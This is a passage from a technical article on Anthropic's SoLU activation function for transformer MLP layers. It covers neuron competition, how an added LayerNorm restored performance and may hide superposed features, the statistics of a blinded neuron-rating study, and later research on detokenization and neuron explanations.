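A neuron needs a much larger input to dominate in a full-sized layer than in a four-neuron example. The model studied in *Neuron to Graph* has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If one of them had an input of 4 and the rest were at zero, its share would be under 2 percent and its output about 0.07. It would need an input of about 8 to get half the share, and at 12 its output would be 11.8. The claim that SoLU preserves a large feature on a single neuron therefore depends on how large the input is, and the input needed rises with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A network can reduce the input needed by learning negative biases. If the other neurons were at −2 instead of zero, an input of about 6 would be enough for half the share.

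Features that occur together also weaken each other, even if each has its own neuron. In the same layer, two neurons with inputs of 12 would output 5.9 each, and ten would output 1.2 each. A token may well have ten features that matter at once, such as its language, its part of speech and the topic of the passage. SoLU would then pass each on at about a tenth of the strength it would have alone. This drawback comes from the competition between neurons and is separate from any loss of superposition.

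In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues applied the softmax separately on each processor, so neurons competed only with others on the same processor. Each MLP layer in these models was divided among several processors, and a softmax over the full layer would have required them to exchange information.

In theory, the split weakens the competition between neurons. If eight processors shared a layer of 3,072 neurons, each would handle 384, and a neuron would need an input of about 6 instead of 8 to get half of its group's softmax weight. A feature could also avoid most of the inhibition by using one neuron in each group. Eight neurons with inputs of 12 would output about 12 each if they were in different groups, but only 1.5 each in an undivided layer. In informal experiments, however, the team saw no substantial effect of the split on performance or interpretability. They split the added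 LayerNorm in the same way, and it rescales the activations in each group before later layers receive them, so SoLU's outputs alone do not determine a feature's final strength.

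## The performance cost and the normalisation that removed it

When Elhage and colleagues first tried SoLU, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text less well. A SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models.

A penalty of that size would probably have kept SoLU out of commercial models. The largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train in 2022, and a company using SoLU would have had to spend millions more for the same performance. Elhage and colleagues also note that interpretability is easy to achieve if performance doesn't matter. A linear regression, for example, is easy to understand but would predict text very badly.

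### Adding a LayerNorm

The team recovered the lost performance by putting a LayerNorm between SoLU and the second matrix of the MLP layer, which became

W₂·LN(SoLU(W₁h + b₁)) + b₂

The LayerNorm was added in the hope that it would fix problems with the size of the activations and make training easier. Neurons were still interpreted using their activations before the LayerNorm.

The team tested the new layer by training models with and without it at a range of sizes, from one layer and 10 million parameters to 64 layers and about 50 billion. Each size was roughly four times the one before. They converted differences in loss into differences in model size. For example, a SoLU model with one billion parameters would score 2 if it had the same loss as an ordinary model with two billion. The SoLU models scored between 0.95 and 1.05 at every size, and the largest scored 1.01. In most cases, this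 range corresponds to a difference in loss of at most 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. (A model whose loss is 0.01 nats lower gives the correct next token about 1 percent more probability on average.) The team thought the differences were probably noise.

A model's average loss can hide a weakness at particular tasks, so the team also ran seven standard tests: Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), ARC and OpenBookQA (science questions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TriviaQA and arithmetic. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and the ordinary models better at TriviaQA, with similar results on the rest. We might expect a model with less superposition to do worse on TriviaQA, which tests recall of many rare facts, but one result out of seven is weak evidence. SoLU slowed training by less than 1 percent.

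The comparison may be slightly unfair to SoLU, because the team used training settings chosen for ordinary models and did not tune them. But it also favours SoLU, because the ordinary models lacked the extra LayerNorm. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) had put a LayerNorm in the same place in GELU models, along with three other changes. In a 125-million-parameter model, leaving out only this LayerNorm raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 15.88 to 16.14. The loss rose by about 0.016 nats, which would be worth roughly 8 percent of model size at the SoLU paper's conversion rate. An ordinary model with the extra LayerNorm might therefore have slightly outperformed SoLU.

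### Why the softmax denominator has no effect

Write Z for the softmax denominator, Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). Since LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, dividing every activation by Z makes no difference:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x·exp(x)/Z) = LN(x·exp(x))

The softmax denominator affects only the activations that researchers read before the LayerNorm. A network with the activation function x·exp(x) and a LayerNorm would train identically, apart from rounding errors. Elhage and colleagues point out that training that network and switching to SoLU afterwards would avoid the small slowdown.

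SoLU's lateral inhibition came from the denominator, so it does not reach the rest of the network. Later layers still receive the effects of the superlinear function x·exp(x). Neurons also compete in a different way, because LayerNorm divides every activation by the standard deviation of the whole layer, which one very active neuron can raise.

The table shows what happens to a feature on one neuron, a feature spread over four, and both together. It leaves out LayerNorm's learned gain and bias.

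| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1.00, 1.00, −1.00, −1.00) |
| (5, 1, −1, −1) | (4.89, 0.02, −0.002, −0.002) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the largest entry in the first row is about nine times the largest entry in the second. After LayerNorm, these entries are 1.73 and 1.00, and the two vectors have the same length. LayerNorm divides the first vector by 1.64 and the second by 0.25, which shrinks the first and enlarges the second. The matrix W₂ could not do this on its own, because if it multiplied the spread-out feature by a large number, it would have to multiply the concentrated feature by the same number wherever the two used the same neuron.

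The second row also shows how superposition can return. There are six ways to give two of the four neurons an input of 1 and the other two an input of −1. SoLU shrinks all six patterns, but LayerNorm restores each one exactly. If each pattern represents a feature, the layer can pass on six features one at a time, as the four-neuron layer did in the earlier example.

LayerNorm does not fully rescale very small activations because, as the formula in *NormFormer* shows, it adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root. If half the neurons in a layer of 3,072 have an input of 1 and half have an input of −1, SoLU's outputs differ from their mean by only about 0.0003. With ε set to 0.00001, a common default, LayerNorm turns them into about ±0.10, instead of the ±1 it would give without ε. In a group of 384 neurons, as when eight processors share the layer, the result would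 be about ±0.64. How much of a spread-out feature LayerNorm restores therefore depends on implementation details such as ε and the group size.

### Two tiers of features

Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU divides features into two tiers. First-tier features line up with neurons and dominate the activations whenever they are present. Second-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is present, because LayerNorm then enlarges what SoLU suppressed.

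A later layer could detect the spread-out feature by subtracting neuron 3's output from neuron 2's. After LayerNorm, this difference is 2.00 when the feature is alone, but only about 0.01 when the concentrated feature is also present, as in the table's last row. With GELU and no LayerNorm, the difference would be about 1 in both cases. SoLU with LayerNorm therefore allows superposition but makes it less reliable, so a network benefits from giving its most important features their own neurons.

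The drawback is that second-tier features may be harder to find than in an ordinary model. They appear before the LayerNorm only as small activations on many neurons, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who reads only the SoLU activations could miss these features and wrongly believe they had understood the whole layer. They suspect the model needs many such features to reach its loss. They still consider SoLU an improvement, because they could understand many more features than before, including some in the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models.

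### Looking for the hidden features

If LayerNorm brings hidden features back, a neuron that seems to have one meaning before LayerNorm should look more mixed afterwards. This is possible because LayerNorm rescales each token differently, which can change how a neuron's examples rank by activation. For example, with inputs of (4, 3, 0, 0), the second neuron has an activation of 0.79 after SoLU, compared with 0.44 for the spread-out feature in the table. LayerNorm reverses their order, changing 0.79 to −0.11 and 0.44 to 1.00.

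The team looked at examples from the whole range of activations for a variety of neurons, not just the strongest. For neurons that seemed interpretable, they had a strong impression that many more examples failed to fit the apparent meaning after LayerNorm, especially when the neuron was only slightly active.

One of the researchers then examined a single neuron more carefully. It seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He sorted about 1,000 examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm. He knew which set each example came from, so his expectations may have influenced the sorting, but the effect was so striking that the team believed it was real.

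Even if it is real, the result covers only one neuron and does not show that the model uses the extra activations. When a token's activations are small, LayerNorm would enlarge noise just as it enlarges a hidden feature. A better test would measure whether the small activations affect the model's predictions. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU paper, proposed such tests in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open problems from January 2023. He suggested looking for neurons with low activations before LayerNorm but large effects on the output, and for tokens on which the MLP layer as a whole matters but no single neuron does.

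Bagiński and colleagues tested these ideas on a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon in 2023. They confirmed that LayerNorm's scaling factor varies with the input. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens when the text repeated the word "ice", but with random words it peaked at about 15 tokens. The team then identified the lowest 10 percent of activations at each position and removed the corresponding values after LayerNorm. They found no distinct group of neurons whose removal did unusual damage. They also looked for positions where the activations mattered to the loss but no neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm did not enlarge the activations there more than at random positions.

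They found no compelling evidence for hidden features but considered the question open. They also warned that they had worked quickly and had not checked their results carefully. The search for neurons whose removal harms the model could easily have missed a hidden feature, because removing one of the many neurons that carry it should do little harm. Comparing positions tests the hypothesis more directly, and the result counts somewhat against it, but only for a few prompts and a very small model.

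### Superposition or easier training

Elhage and colleagues argue that the loss and recovery of performance support the superposition hypothesis. If models rely on superposition, making it harder should lower their performance, and allowing it again should restore some of what was lost. SoLU seems to have had the first effect and the added LayerNorm the second. The team called this the first real evidence for preferring superposition to other explanations of mixed neurons, but described it as circumstantial.

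However, LayerNorm may have helped by correcting the size of the activations, which is why the team originally added it. At the start of training, each neuron's softmax share in a layer of n neurons is roughly 1/n, so SoLU multiplies the neuron's input by about 1/n. GELU multiplies a small input by about 1/2. With 3,072 neurons, SoLU's outputs would be about 1,500 times smaller than GELU's. In principle, the network could compensate by learning larger weights in W₂, but this might take a long time with training settings chosen for GELU. The problem would also be worse in wider layers, which could explain why larger models lost more performance. Splitting the softmax across processors would reduce the effect.

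*A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar loss and recovery in machine translation, and explains them without superposition. The researchers replaced ReLU with softmax in the MLP layers of a small German-to-English translation model. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell from 34.22 to 33.08. Adding a LayerNorm after the MLP layer brought the score back to 34.21. The ratio of the variance of the layer's output to that of the residual stream it was added to was 0.27 with ReLU, 0.01 with softmax, and 0.34 with softmax and LayerNorm. They concluded that softmax had made the layer's output too small, relative to the residual stream, to have much effect.

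This explanation could apply to SoLU, but the experiment does not rule out superposition. Shen and colleagues used softmax alone, without multiplying by x, and put the LayerNorm after the second matrix instead of before it. Their LayerNorm still cancels the softmax denominator, because dividing by the denominator scales the whole output by a single number. The LayerNorm could therefore have restored overlapping features as well as the output's overall size.

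LayerNorm also helps models that have no softmax in their MLP layers, but apparently not enough to explain the whole recovery. Shleifer and colleagues attribute the benefit of their changes to more even training, since the early layers of an ordinary transformer receive much larger gradients than the later ones. In their 125-million-parameter model, the LayerNorm inside the MLP layer lowered the loss by about 0.016 nats. By the SoLU paper's conversion between model size and loss, a model 30 to 50 percent smaller would have a loss roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats higher. The general benefit of LayerNorm would therefore cover between a tenth and a quarter of the gap. The rest must come from something specific to SoLU, which could equally be its tiny outputs or its effect on superposition.

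LayerNorm could even help features that already have their own neurons. In the earlier example of ten neurons with inputs of 12 in a layer of 3,072, SoLU cut each neuron's output to about a tenth of what it would be if that neuron were active alone. LayerNorm raises this fraction to about a third (17.5 compared with 55.4). A model with no superposition would therefore probably benefit from adding LayerNorm.

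Limiting the number of active neurons appears to worsen performance even without SoLU's problem with scale. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. In each MLP layer, they kept the K largest activations and set the rest to zero, which left no small activations for a later step to enlarge. From 35 models, they estimated that loss is proportional to M^−0.038 × K^−0.015, where M is the number of neurons divided by the model's width. By this estimate, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and the layer needs about 2.3 times as many neurons to make up for it.

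This supports the idea that SoLU alone lost performance partly because it restricted how many neurons could work together. But keeping only eight neurons active also prevents a model from using more than eight clean features at once, so the performance loss doesn't necessarily come from lost superposition.

Superposition can improve performance in toy models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), networks with 10,240 features had lower losses when they used strong superposition, and their loss fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison with open language models, whose loss fell with width at a similar rate (an exponent of 0.91). They caution that the supporting measurements concern the final part of the model, which scores possible next tokens, and do not establish why loss falls in the network as a whole. The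 similarity is therefore weak evidence about why LayerNorm helped SoLU.

A more direct test would replace the LayerNorm with a single learned constant for each layer. This would correct the overall size of SoLU's outputs, but it could not enlarge tokens with small activations more than tokens with large ones. If the constant recovered most of the lost performance, the recovery seen with the LayerNorm would no longer be evidence for superposition. If it recovered little, the benefit would probably come from rescaling each token separately. Researchers would still have to determine how much of that benefit went to hidden features and how much to clean features that occur together.

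## The blinded rating of 660 neurons

With the added LayerNorm, SoLU models predicted text as well as ordinary ones. To test whether the SoLU models' neurons were easier to understand, Elhage and colleagues had people rate neurons from both kinds of model without knowing which kind each came from.

### How the raters judged a neuron

A thorough study of even one neuron takes a long time. Researchers studying curve detectors in an image model wrote two papers and used seven lines of evidence to investigate a handful of neurons. Elhage and colleagues wanted to cover hundreds, so they measured only whether a short look at a neuron suggested a plausible interpretation. They expected mistakes in both directions, since a plausible interpretation may be wrong and a short look may miss a simple meaning.

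For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron was strongly active. Red highlighting marked the active tokens, and its shade showed how large each activation was. After one to two minutes, the rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. The instructions gave the word "apple" and "any phrase relating to music" as examples of such rules or categories.

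The team used models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, they drew 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model, for a total of 600. They took another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, to separate the effects of the two changes. Rating all 660 neurons once, at one to two minutes each, would take 11 to 22 hours.

Three of the paper's authors did the rating. They saw the neurons in random order, without labels showing which model each came from, so they could not simply favour their own models. The blinding may have been imperfect, because SoLU shrinks weak activations and a rater who knew this might have guessed the model from the highlighting. Elhage and colleagues do not report how they divided the neurons among the raters.

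The models also differed from GPT-3 in several ways, such as processing up to 8,192 tokens at once and training on a larger proportion of books. The team could not rule out that SoLU's effect depends on such choices.

### What the raters found

In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters judged about 35 percent of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 percent in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 percent. The 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

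All three raters judged about 60 percent of SoLU neurons interpretable. Two of them judged about 40 percent of ordinary neurons interpretable, while the third judged about 20 percent. When they discussed the results afterwards, the third rater seemed to have a higher standard and to be less willing to ignore small activations.

SoLU's effect on the highlighting may explain why a higher standard lowered only the ordinary model's score. Suppose a neuron in a layer of 3,072 receives an input of 8 on one token and 4 on another, while every other neuron receives zero. GELU turns these inputs into activations of about 8 and 4, so the second token is highlighted half as strongly as the first. SoLU turns them into 3.94 and 0.07, so the second highlight is less than 2 percent as strong as the first and would be almost invisible. A rater who objected to weak, unrelated activations would therefore see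 many in the ordinary model and few in the SoLU model. Elhage and colleagues thought a stricter definition of "interpretable" might reveal a larger benefit, but they hesitated to conclude much from one rater.

### How much could be chance

Sixty neurons are a small sample. We estimated the margins of error below ourselves from the percentages and sample sizes in the SoLU paper, using the standard formulas that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for tests of language models.

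If a share p₁ of n₁ neurons is interpretable in one model and a share p₂ of n₂ in another, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large. For shares of 35 and 60 percent with 60 neurons each, the standard error is √(0.0038 + 0.0040) = 0.088, so the margin is about 17 percentage points.

| Comparison | Neurons | Interpretable | Difference (points) | 95% range |
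|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and SoLU, one of the smaller sizes | 60 and 60 | 35% and 60% | 25 | 8 to 42 |
| Ordinary and SoLU, four smaller sizes combined | 240 and 240 | 35% and 60% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| Ordinary and SoLU, 64 layers | 60 and 60 | 33% and 42% | 9 | −8 to 26 |
| Ordinary and LayerNorm only, 16 layers | 60 and 60 | 35% and 47% | 12 | −5 to 29 |

The gap in the smaller models is very unlikely to be due to chance. But at 64 layers the difference is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily arise if SoLU had no effect. Reducing the margin of error to 9 percentage points would have required rating about 220 neurons from each model.

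The effect of the LayerNorm is just as uncertain. The model with only the LayerNorm scored about 12 points above the ordinary model and about 13 below the SoLU model, and each difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. The LayerNorm alone might have no effect on interpretability, or it might account for most of the improvement. The ordinary models lacked the LayerNorm, so part of the 25-point gap between them and the SoLU models may come from the LayerNorm instead of SoLU.

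These margins assume that the ratings are independent. Miller warns that the simple formula understates the error when observations come in related groups, and in one reading test the corrected standard error was about three times as large. Here, neurons are grouped by training run and by rater. The margin on the combined gap would have to be nearly three times as large to include zero. That seems unlikely, since the gap was similar at all four sizes and appeared in all three raters' ratings.

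### The drop at 64 layers

SoLU still seemed to give a strong gain at 12 billion parameters. Elhage and colleagues therefore described the change at 50 billion, the size of the 64-layer model, as a sharp transition, and doubted whether the benefit would continue in larger models. They did not know the cause but suggested two possibilities.

Larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in one or two minutes. The team had the impression that this was true of the 64-layer model. Its neurons might still have single meanings that take longer to find. Alternatively, something about very deep models or how they train may weaken SoLU's effect.

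If harder concepts fully explained the fall in the SoLU score, we would expect ordinary neurons to become harder to interpret too. But their score barely changed, from about 35 percent in the smaller models to 33 percent at 64 layers. Had it fallen by the same proportion as the SoLU score, it would have been about 25 percent. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the 33 percent is based on only 60 neurons and has a margin of error of about 12 points.

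Automated ratings give the idea some support. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations of neurons were poor for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on that work, also describes scores that fall with a neuron's depth and drop steeply as the explained model grows. But these scores measure how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, which is more demanding than finding a common theme. A larger model could therefore score lower even if people found its neurons' themes just as easily.

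There may not have been a sharp transition. The gain from SoLU was 16 points smaller at 64 layers than in the smaller models, but the margin of error on that comparison is about 19 points. The evidence that SoLU neurons themselves became less interpretable is somewhat better, since their score fell by 18 points with a margin of 14. Even this is less convincing than it looks, because the team picked out the 64-layer model only after seeing the results for all five sizes. The 60 neurons are also fewer than one per layer, too few to show whether the problem was concentrated at a particular depth.

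### What the rating leaves out

Raters saw only snippets of text that activated the neuron. Outside those snippets, they couldn't check whether text that fitted their interpretation left the neuron inactive. They could therefore mistake a neuron that responds only to jazz for one that responds to music in general. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this risk.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that rating only the strongest examples is equivalent to measuring recall, the share of a neuron's activations that fit the label. In their example, a neuron responds to two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" is the right label, but "animal" also has perfect recall, because all three pictures that activate the neuron show animals. Precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron,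 is 100 percent for "pet" and 50 percent for "animal".

The researchers then tested 18 measures for scoring a label. They took a correct label, doubled the number of inputs it covered by adding random ones, and checked whether the score fell. Recall did not fall for any neuron. When they instead removed half of the inputs the label covered, recall fell for almost 99 percent of neurons. Only five measures passed both tests, including the correlation between the label and the activations across all inputs.

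Recall can therefore reveal a label that is too narrow, which is the usual problem with a mixed neuron. If a neuron responds to both Korean and HTTP requests, the label "Korean" leaves out the HTTP requests. But the SoLU raters could notice this only if both features appeared among the strongest activations. They could also miss a mixture by choosing a broad label. "Music" would cover a neuron that responds to both opera reviews and guitar chords, although the model may represent these as separate features.

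Checking a label on all inputs is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that checking one label for one neuron in an image model would cost about $600 with three raters per image. Raters in their trial also made mistakes in about 13 percent of judgements. If a concept appears in one of 1,000 images, a rater with that error rate would wrongly mark it as present in about 130 images and correctly in about one.

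They showed raters mainly images that strongly activated the neuron and that a model scored as likely to match the label. They then weighted the ratings to correct for this selection, so that the result still estimated the correlation across all images. This took about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling. Combining several people's ratings according to their error rates reduced the number needed by roughly another factor of five. A similar approach might have let the Anthropic team check their raters' interpretations on text that did not activate the neurons.

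No method of rating neurons can measure what fraction of a layer's features people understand. Suppose 60 percent of the neurons in a layer of 3,072 each represent one feature, and the layer also represents 10,000 features that are spread over many neurons. Raters would find 60 percent of the neurons interpretable, but those neurons would account for only about 16 percent of the features. SoLU with LayerNorm may create this situation, because features spread over many neurons are small in the activations that raters see.

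### Why SoLU could raise the score without separating features

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper because they had become less confident in their measure. They had hoped that a neuron whose strongest activations share one meaning would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to make the strongest activations share one meaning. They concluded that the measure was probably not a good guide for choosing an architecture, although it may still show that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than others.

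The score can improve while a neuron stays mixed. Suppose a layer has four neurons. Feature A activates only neuron 1, and feature B activates neurons 1 and 2 equally. The features are equally common and never occur together. Each gives the neurons it activates an input between 2.5 and 3.5, with the same distribution for both features, and the other neurons receive zero.

With GELU, neuron 1's activation depends only on its own input, so its strongest examples are an even mixture of A and B, and a rater would mark it as not interpretable. With SoLU, neuron 2 accounts for almost half of the softmax whenever B is present. Neuron 1's activation is then at most 1.70 for B and at least 2.01 for A. All of its strongest examples now contain A, so a rater would mark it as interpretable, even though its incoming weights are the same and it still responds to B.

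The added LayerNorm also restores most of B's strength before the activations reach later layers. With inputs of 3, neuron 1's activation after SoLU exceeds an inactive neuron's by 2.61 for A and 1.43 for B. After the LayerNorm, these differences are 2.31 and 2.00, so B's signal rises from 55 percent of A's to 87 percent. However, the raters saw only the activations before the LayerNorm.

We cannot tell from the example how much of the 25-point gap arose this way. The model with only the LayerNorm also scored higher, and if that improvement was real, competition between neurons cannot explain it, because that model had no softmax in its MLP layers. OpenAI also improved its explanation scores by training models with different activation functions, which suggests that the choice of activation function matters more generally. But a high explanation score also mainly reflects a neuron's strongest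 activations, so it has a similar weakness.

When Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with learned features in 2023, they avoided this problem by rating examples from the whole range of activations. Their rater scored 412 activation intervals from 162 neurons and learned features on a scale of up to 14 points. The scale covered the rater's confidence, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the unit's effect on the next token. The researchers considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, and the median interval for learned features scored 12. They tested a ReLU model, so this gave no new score for SoLU.

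The same test divides a unit's activations into 11 equal intervals, so it would also need adjusting for SoLU. Suppose a neuron in a layer of 3,072 receives inputs up to 12 while the other neurons stay at zero. With GELU, the lowest interval would cover inputs from zero to about 1.2. With SoLU, it would cover inputs up to about 6.4, more than half the range. Most of the weaker responses that the new method was meant to examine would fall into a single interval. Dividing the input range into equal intervals instead would avoid this.

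## What SoLU models revealed and how others tested them

Besides rating random neurons, Elhage and colleagues explored the SoLU models informally and described the neurons that caught their attention. They did not try to be systematic or to compare these models with ordinary ones, but before they used SoLU, they had been unable to find most of what they describe.

### The base64 neuron

The best-supported example is a neuron in a one-block model that seems to be active only on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. Because the model has only one block, researchers can also read the neuron's effect on the output directly from the weights.

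When the neuron is active, the MLP layer adds the neuron's column of W₂, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In a deeper model, later layers could use this vector in many ways. In a one-layer model, the only matrix left is the unembedding, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the residual stream. The neuron therefore changes each token's score by its activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the token's row with the neuron's column.

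Suppose the neuron's column is (1, −2), the row for the fragment "xQ" is (2, −1) and the row for "the" is (0, 1). The fixed numbers are 2 + 2 = 4 for "xQ" and −2 for "the", so an activation of 0.5 raises the score of "xQ" by 2 and lowers that of "the" by 1. After the final softmax, the ratio of the probability of "xQ" to that of "the" is about 20 times what it would be without the neuron.

For the real neuron, the team found that these numbers make tokens that look like pieces of random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. The neuron therefore implements the simple rule that base64 text is likely to continue as base64. The same model has neurons for text in capitals and for a number followed by a comma, as in "4,000".

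The weights are good evidence because they are independent of the texts that suggested the label. However, LayerNorm rescales the activations differently on each token, so the weights show which tokens the neuron favours but not how strongly it favours them in a given text. They also can't show that base64 is the only thing that activates the neuron.

### Early, middle and late neurons

In models with 16 to 64 layers, the team found different kinds of neurons at different depths. Many early neurons join tokens into words, which the team calls "de-tokenization". For example, one neuron activates on the token "ing" when it follows "Trend". An MLP layer processes each position separately, so an attention layer must first bring information about "Trend" to the position of "ing".

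Other early neurons distinguish uses of the same token. Three neurons respond to "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them responds to the English word. Separate neurons respond to "<" in Python code, online chat logs and web pages.

Neurons in the middle layers often represent more abstract concepts. One responds to numbers only when they count people, whether the numbers are written as digits or words. Others respond to famous people or geographic regions, and one seems to help parse the columns of plain-text tables.

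Neurons in the late layers often turn words back into tokens. One in the last layer is active on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another is active on "n" and promotes "app", as in "nappies". Elhage and colleagues compare such a neuron to an extra entry in the output vocabulary that is available only after certain tokens.

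The team also saw neurons "split" as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written with 0 to 9 and a to f), while a larger one has separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". A neuron for German words that look like English ones can split into neurons for single words, such as "die". This fits Gurnee and colleagues' suspicion that larger models divide simple properties of text into more specific features.

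If splitting is common, larger models need more labels even when every neuron has a single clear meaning. But many of the new neurons follow a formula, such as "token X in language Y", so researchers could study them as a family. In vision models, grouping neurons into families made some circuits up to 50 times simpler to describe.

Elhage and colleagues say they are not highly confident in their interpretations of most of these neurons, and they call the depth pattern very preliminary. They report no counts of each kind of neuron by layer, so the pattern could partly reflect which neurons people find easy to recognise. They also did not study splitting in detail.

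### Later evidence for the depth pattern

Researchers have since found strong evidence that early layers assemble words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B into two pieces each. They then compared the residual stream at the second piece, late in the model, with the one the intact word produces. The model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or" (cosine similarity 0.91), but "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48).

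To find out which layers were responsible, they copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. "Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so any difference at that position must arrive through attention. For pairs like this, copying the output of the second block's attention layer moved the result 53 percent of the way towards the successful word. Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output moved the result only 1 percent of the way, while copying the output of the same block's MLP layer moved it 53 percent. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the second.

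Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. But they tested only words that have their own token, not the rarer words that a model must always assemble, and they tested whole layers instead of neurons. Scaling the MLP output up or down changed the result smoothly, which they take as evidence that the layer does not look up each word separately. We would expect the same smooth change even if a single neuron had recognised the word, because scaling the layer's output also scales that neuron's contribution. The result is therefore compatible with neurons like the one for "Trending".

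Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found the attention half of this process in GPT-2's weights without running the model. They isolated the part of each first-layer attention score that depends only on the two tokens involved. Each of the layer's twelve attention heads computes its own scores, and for the token "iens", two of them scored "sap" highest, as in "sapiens".

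There is also evidence that the first and last layers are more specific to one language than the middle ones. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on five languages and extracted features with transcoders. These are networks similar to sparse autoencoders that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output. The researchers scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (active equally often in all five). Average scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end.

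Many of the language-specific features in early layers represented a single token, much like the "die" neurons. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B and in a model trained without English, but not in a model with only four layers. These results concern learned features, so they support the order of processing but don't show that single neurons carry it out.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposed a similar sequence for GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, in which the models join tokens into words, build up features, turn these into candidate next tokens, and finally remove unhelpful candidates. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but deleting a middle layer did little damage. The researchers also converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, and found that these predictions moved little towards the final one in the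 first half of the model. Neurons that promote particular tokens became common after that, followed by neurons that suppress them.

Lad and colleagues call this evidence tentative and say the stages overlap. They also found that attention to the previous five tokens falls with depth, as we would expect if early layers assemble words. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) objects that the fall is gradual and might only mean that later layers draw on a wider range of tokens.

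*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) traced the neurons that best identify particular concepts in a multilingual model. These neurons were concentrated in the first layers and scarce by layer 10, and their number then peaked twice more. The first layer also had the most of them before training, because an untrained model can identify a concept only by the words that texts share. An early-layer neuron that seems to represent a concept may therefore be responding to particular words.

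The claim about late neurons has the least support. Arora and colleagues found that in one subject-verb agreement circuit, middle-layer neurons track whether the noun is plural, while neurons in very late layers track the form of the coming verb. This fits a shift from representing meaning to producing output. But nobody appears to have tested directly whether late neurons help produce words piece by piece, as the "st" neuron seems to.

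### Describing every neuron in a SoLU model

Nanda later released small SoLU models and Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts that most activate each of their neurons. For example, one neuron in the one-layer model is active on "the" after "love" in what look like comments on craft blogs. These models let people outside Anthropic study SoLU without training their own. Bagiński and colleagues used the one-layer model to search for features that SoLU suppresses and LayerNorm may restore.

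*Neuron to Graph* used a six-layer model, with 18,432 neurons, to test an automatic way of describing neurons. Its method starts from the 20 texts in Neuroscope that most activate a neuron and uses ten of them to build a description:

1. Find the token with the highest activation in each text and cut away the text before it, keeping just enough to preserve at least half of that activation.
2. Replace each remaining token with a blank and measure how far the activation falls, to see which tokens matter.
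3. Swap the important tokens for likely alternatives suggested by another language model, and keep the new texts that still activate the neuron at least half as strongly.
4. Merge the results into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the earlier tokens they depend on.

The graph can then predict when the neuron will be active on the other ten texts, where "active" means above half of its maximum activation. The table compares its F1 scores with those of two simpler methods. One stores every token that activated the neuron, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

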